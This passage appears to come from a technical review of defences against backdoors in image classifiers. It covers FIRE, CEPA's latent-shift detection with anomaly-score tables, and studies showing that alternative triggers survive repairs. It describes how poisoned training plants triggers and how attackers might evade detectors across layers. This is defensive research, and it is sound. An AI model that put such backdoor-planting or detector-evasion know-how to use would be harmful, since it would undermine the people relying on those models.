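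With a single flagged image, the first estimate consists largely of that image's own content. Writing z for the image's latent vector, z_blur for its altered copy's and c for the clean average, the corrected vector is

z − ½(z − c) − ½(z − z_blur) = ½c + ½z_blur

Half of the result is the average clean image, and only 18% to 29% of first images in these attacks came out right. As more images arrive, their individual content averages out.

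FIRE tries the layers in order and stops at the first correction that changes the prediction, but it can't check whether the new prediction is right. It takes about 12 to 17 milliseconds per image on this network, while ZIP, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, takes 1.4 seconds. By the tenth image, FIRE was more accurate than ZIP in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Shrinking and padding the image worked better against the frequency pattern, at 78.9%, and took three milliseconds.

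### CEPA: searching for a common shift

An earlier method, CEPA, doesn't need flagged images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, let every clean image x have its own pixel change δₓ but require all the changes to have a similar effect inside the network. For each candidate target class t, CEPA minimises the average over the images of

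−log p_t(x + δₓ) + λ·‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

where p_t is the model's probability for class t, f gives the activations at a chosen layer, and μ is the average shift. The second term pulls the shifts together but pushes nothing apart, so this isn't a contrastive loss. CEPA has no mask and no fixed size limit. It starts from unchanged images and looks for small changes that send at least 90% of them to the candidate class.

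A class is suspicious if its average shift μ is unusually long, or if its shifts vary unusually little relative to that length. Li and colleagues expect a long shift because the trigger has to overpower the image's ordinary features. Iwahana and colleagues look for a short one, but they measure the smallest latent shift that would reach the target class, whereas CEPA measures the shift that a small pixel change produces. A backdoor can cause both by bringing the boundary closer and making the network react more strongly to small changes.

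The table gives the anomaly scores for CIFAR-10, with one model per row. A score above 2 counts as suspicious.

| Model | Layer 5, length | Layer 5, consistency | Layer 13, length | Layer 13, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.47 | 2.54 | 9.13 | 3.58 |
| Overlay at 15% | 7.25 | 2.25 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Warp | 7.11 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 2.72 |
| Chessboard | 7.48 | 5.72 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.02 |

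At layer 5, CEPA detects all four backdoors, three of which are global. At layer 13 it misses the chessboard backdoor, so detection depends on the choice of layer. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and flagging the model if any score reaches 2, but this rule would also flag the clean model.

Given only the recovered shift μ, Li and colleagues searched for a pixel change that would produce it in each test image. The network assigned between 81% and 93% of the changed images to the target class. For the patch trigger, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real one but didn't look like it.

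CEPA also detected the backdoor when the attacker trained the network to make the trigger's shifts vary, and this attacker had to poison half the training data to reach an attack success rate of 75%. But the attacker varied the shifts in the second-to-last layer while the defender looked at layer 5, so an attack on several layers at once might do better. CEPA is also slow. Its search took about two hours on a CIFAR-10 model that took 20 minutes to train.

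*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector that also estimates the backdoor from internal activations without assuming how the attacker adds the trigger. It compared favourably with various published defences.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

If a backdoor is a direction in latent space, many pixel patterns might produce a shift in that direction. Qiao and colleagues had already found a range of working patches around a single planted one. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter constructed new patches for backdoored models without knowing the original trigger. The patches worked about as well as the original or better, and they also worked on images that hadn't been used to make them. The same procedure failed on clean models, which is good evidence that the patches exploited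 the backdoor. However, a person had to choose the patterns, and the study covered only patch triggers.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad, Franch and colleagues, extends the idea to overlays, warps and input-aware triggers. According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers are inevitable, but it contains no formal theorem. It defines a trigger as a small change to an image that makes the model predict the target class with high probability. It then assumes robustness, meaning that most small disturbances neither stop the trigger from working nor change the predicted class of a clean image.

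Robustness alone implies that slightly altered versions of the trigger also work, but not that visibly different triggers exist. To show that they do, Abad and colleagues argue that the original trigger shifts most images in a common direction, that the final layer responds strongly to this direction, and that a network which compresses images into far fewer features must offer many ways to produce the shift. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a different trigger can produce the shift within a given limit on pixel changes.

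After repairing the models with either BAN (Xu and colleagues' method) or neural attention distillation, they searched for faint changes to each image that would make the model predict the target class and shift the image's features in the backdoor's direction. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 in percent, where random guessing would give about 10%.

| Backdoor | Original trigger, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Original trigger, after distillation | Alternatives, after distillation |
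|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Overlay | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Warp | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Fine-tuning on the real trigger with correct labels, the best case for any repair based on inversion, gave a similar result for the patch, the overlay and the warp. The original trigger nearly stopped working, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Fine-tuning on the alternatives didn't help much either, as new ones still had an ASR of at least 95% for those three backdoors on CIFAR-10.

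However, the experiment may overstate how much of the backdoor survives. Small changes tailored to one image can fool ordinary networks too, but Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers and don't report running the same search on them. Moving in the backdoor's direction isn't decisive evidence either, because that direction raises the target class's score, and any successful change must do the same. A search for the target class without guidance from the backdoor reached similar success rates and alignment. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large, but ordinary adversarial examples could produce the same result.

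When they searched for any wrong class, the attacker's target was among the least common results. This is consistent with the short shifts that Iwahana and colleagues found, because the target class stands out only when one shift has to work for every image. For a single image, the nearest boundary usually belongs to some other class.

### Judging a reconstruction

How closely a recovered trigger resembles the attacker's is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is for repair. InverTune's repairs for global triggers succeeded without a close resemblance, and even a repair based on a perfect copy can leave other triggers working. Resemblance matters more when the defender wants to find the poisoned samples in a training set or know which sticker to look for on a road sign.

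Comparing latent shifts is more informative because it tests whether the recovered trigger affects the network as the real one does. The comparison can still be misleading, as it was for the overlay when BTI-DBF ran without its mask. It also requires the real trigger, so it is useful to researchers but not to defenders. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that current inversion methods don't guarantee that a recovered pattern is more than an adversarial perturbation. Running the same search on clean models is a simple way to check this.

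A repair needs a similar control, a model that never had a backdoor. After neutralising the recovered trigger, an evaluator can search both models for new triggers, with the same limit on pixel changes. If the search succeeds 80% of the time on both, the remaining weakness is probably ordinary, but if the rate on the clean model is only 20%, much of the backdoor is still there.
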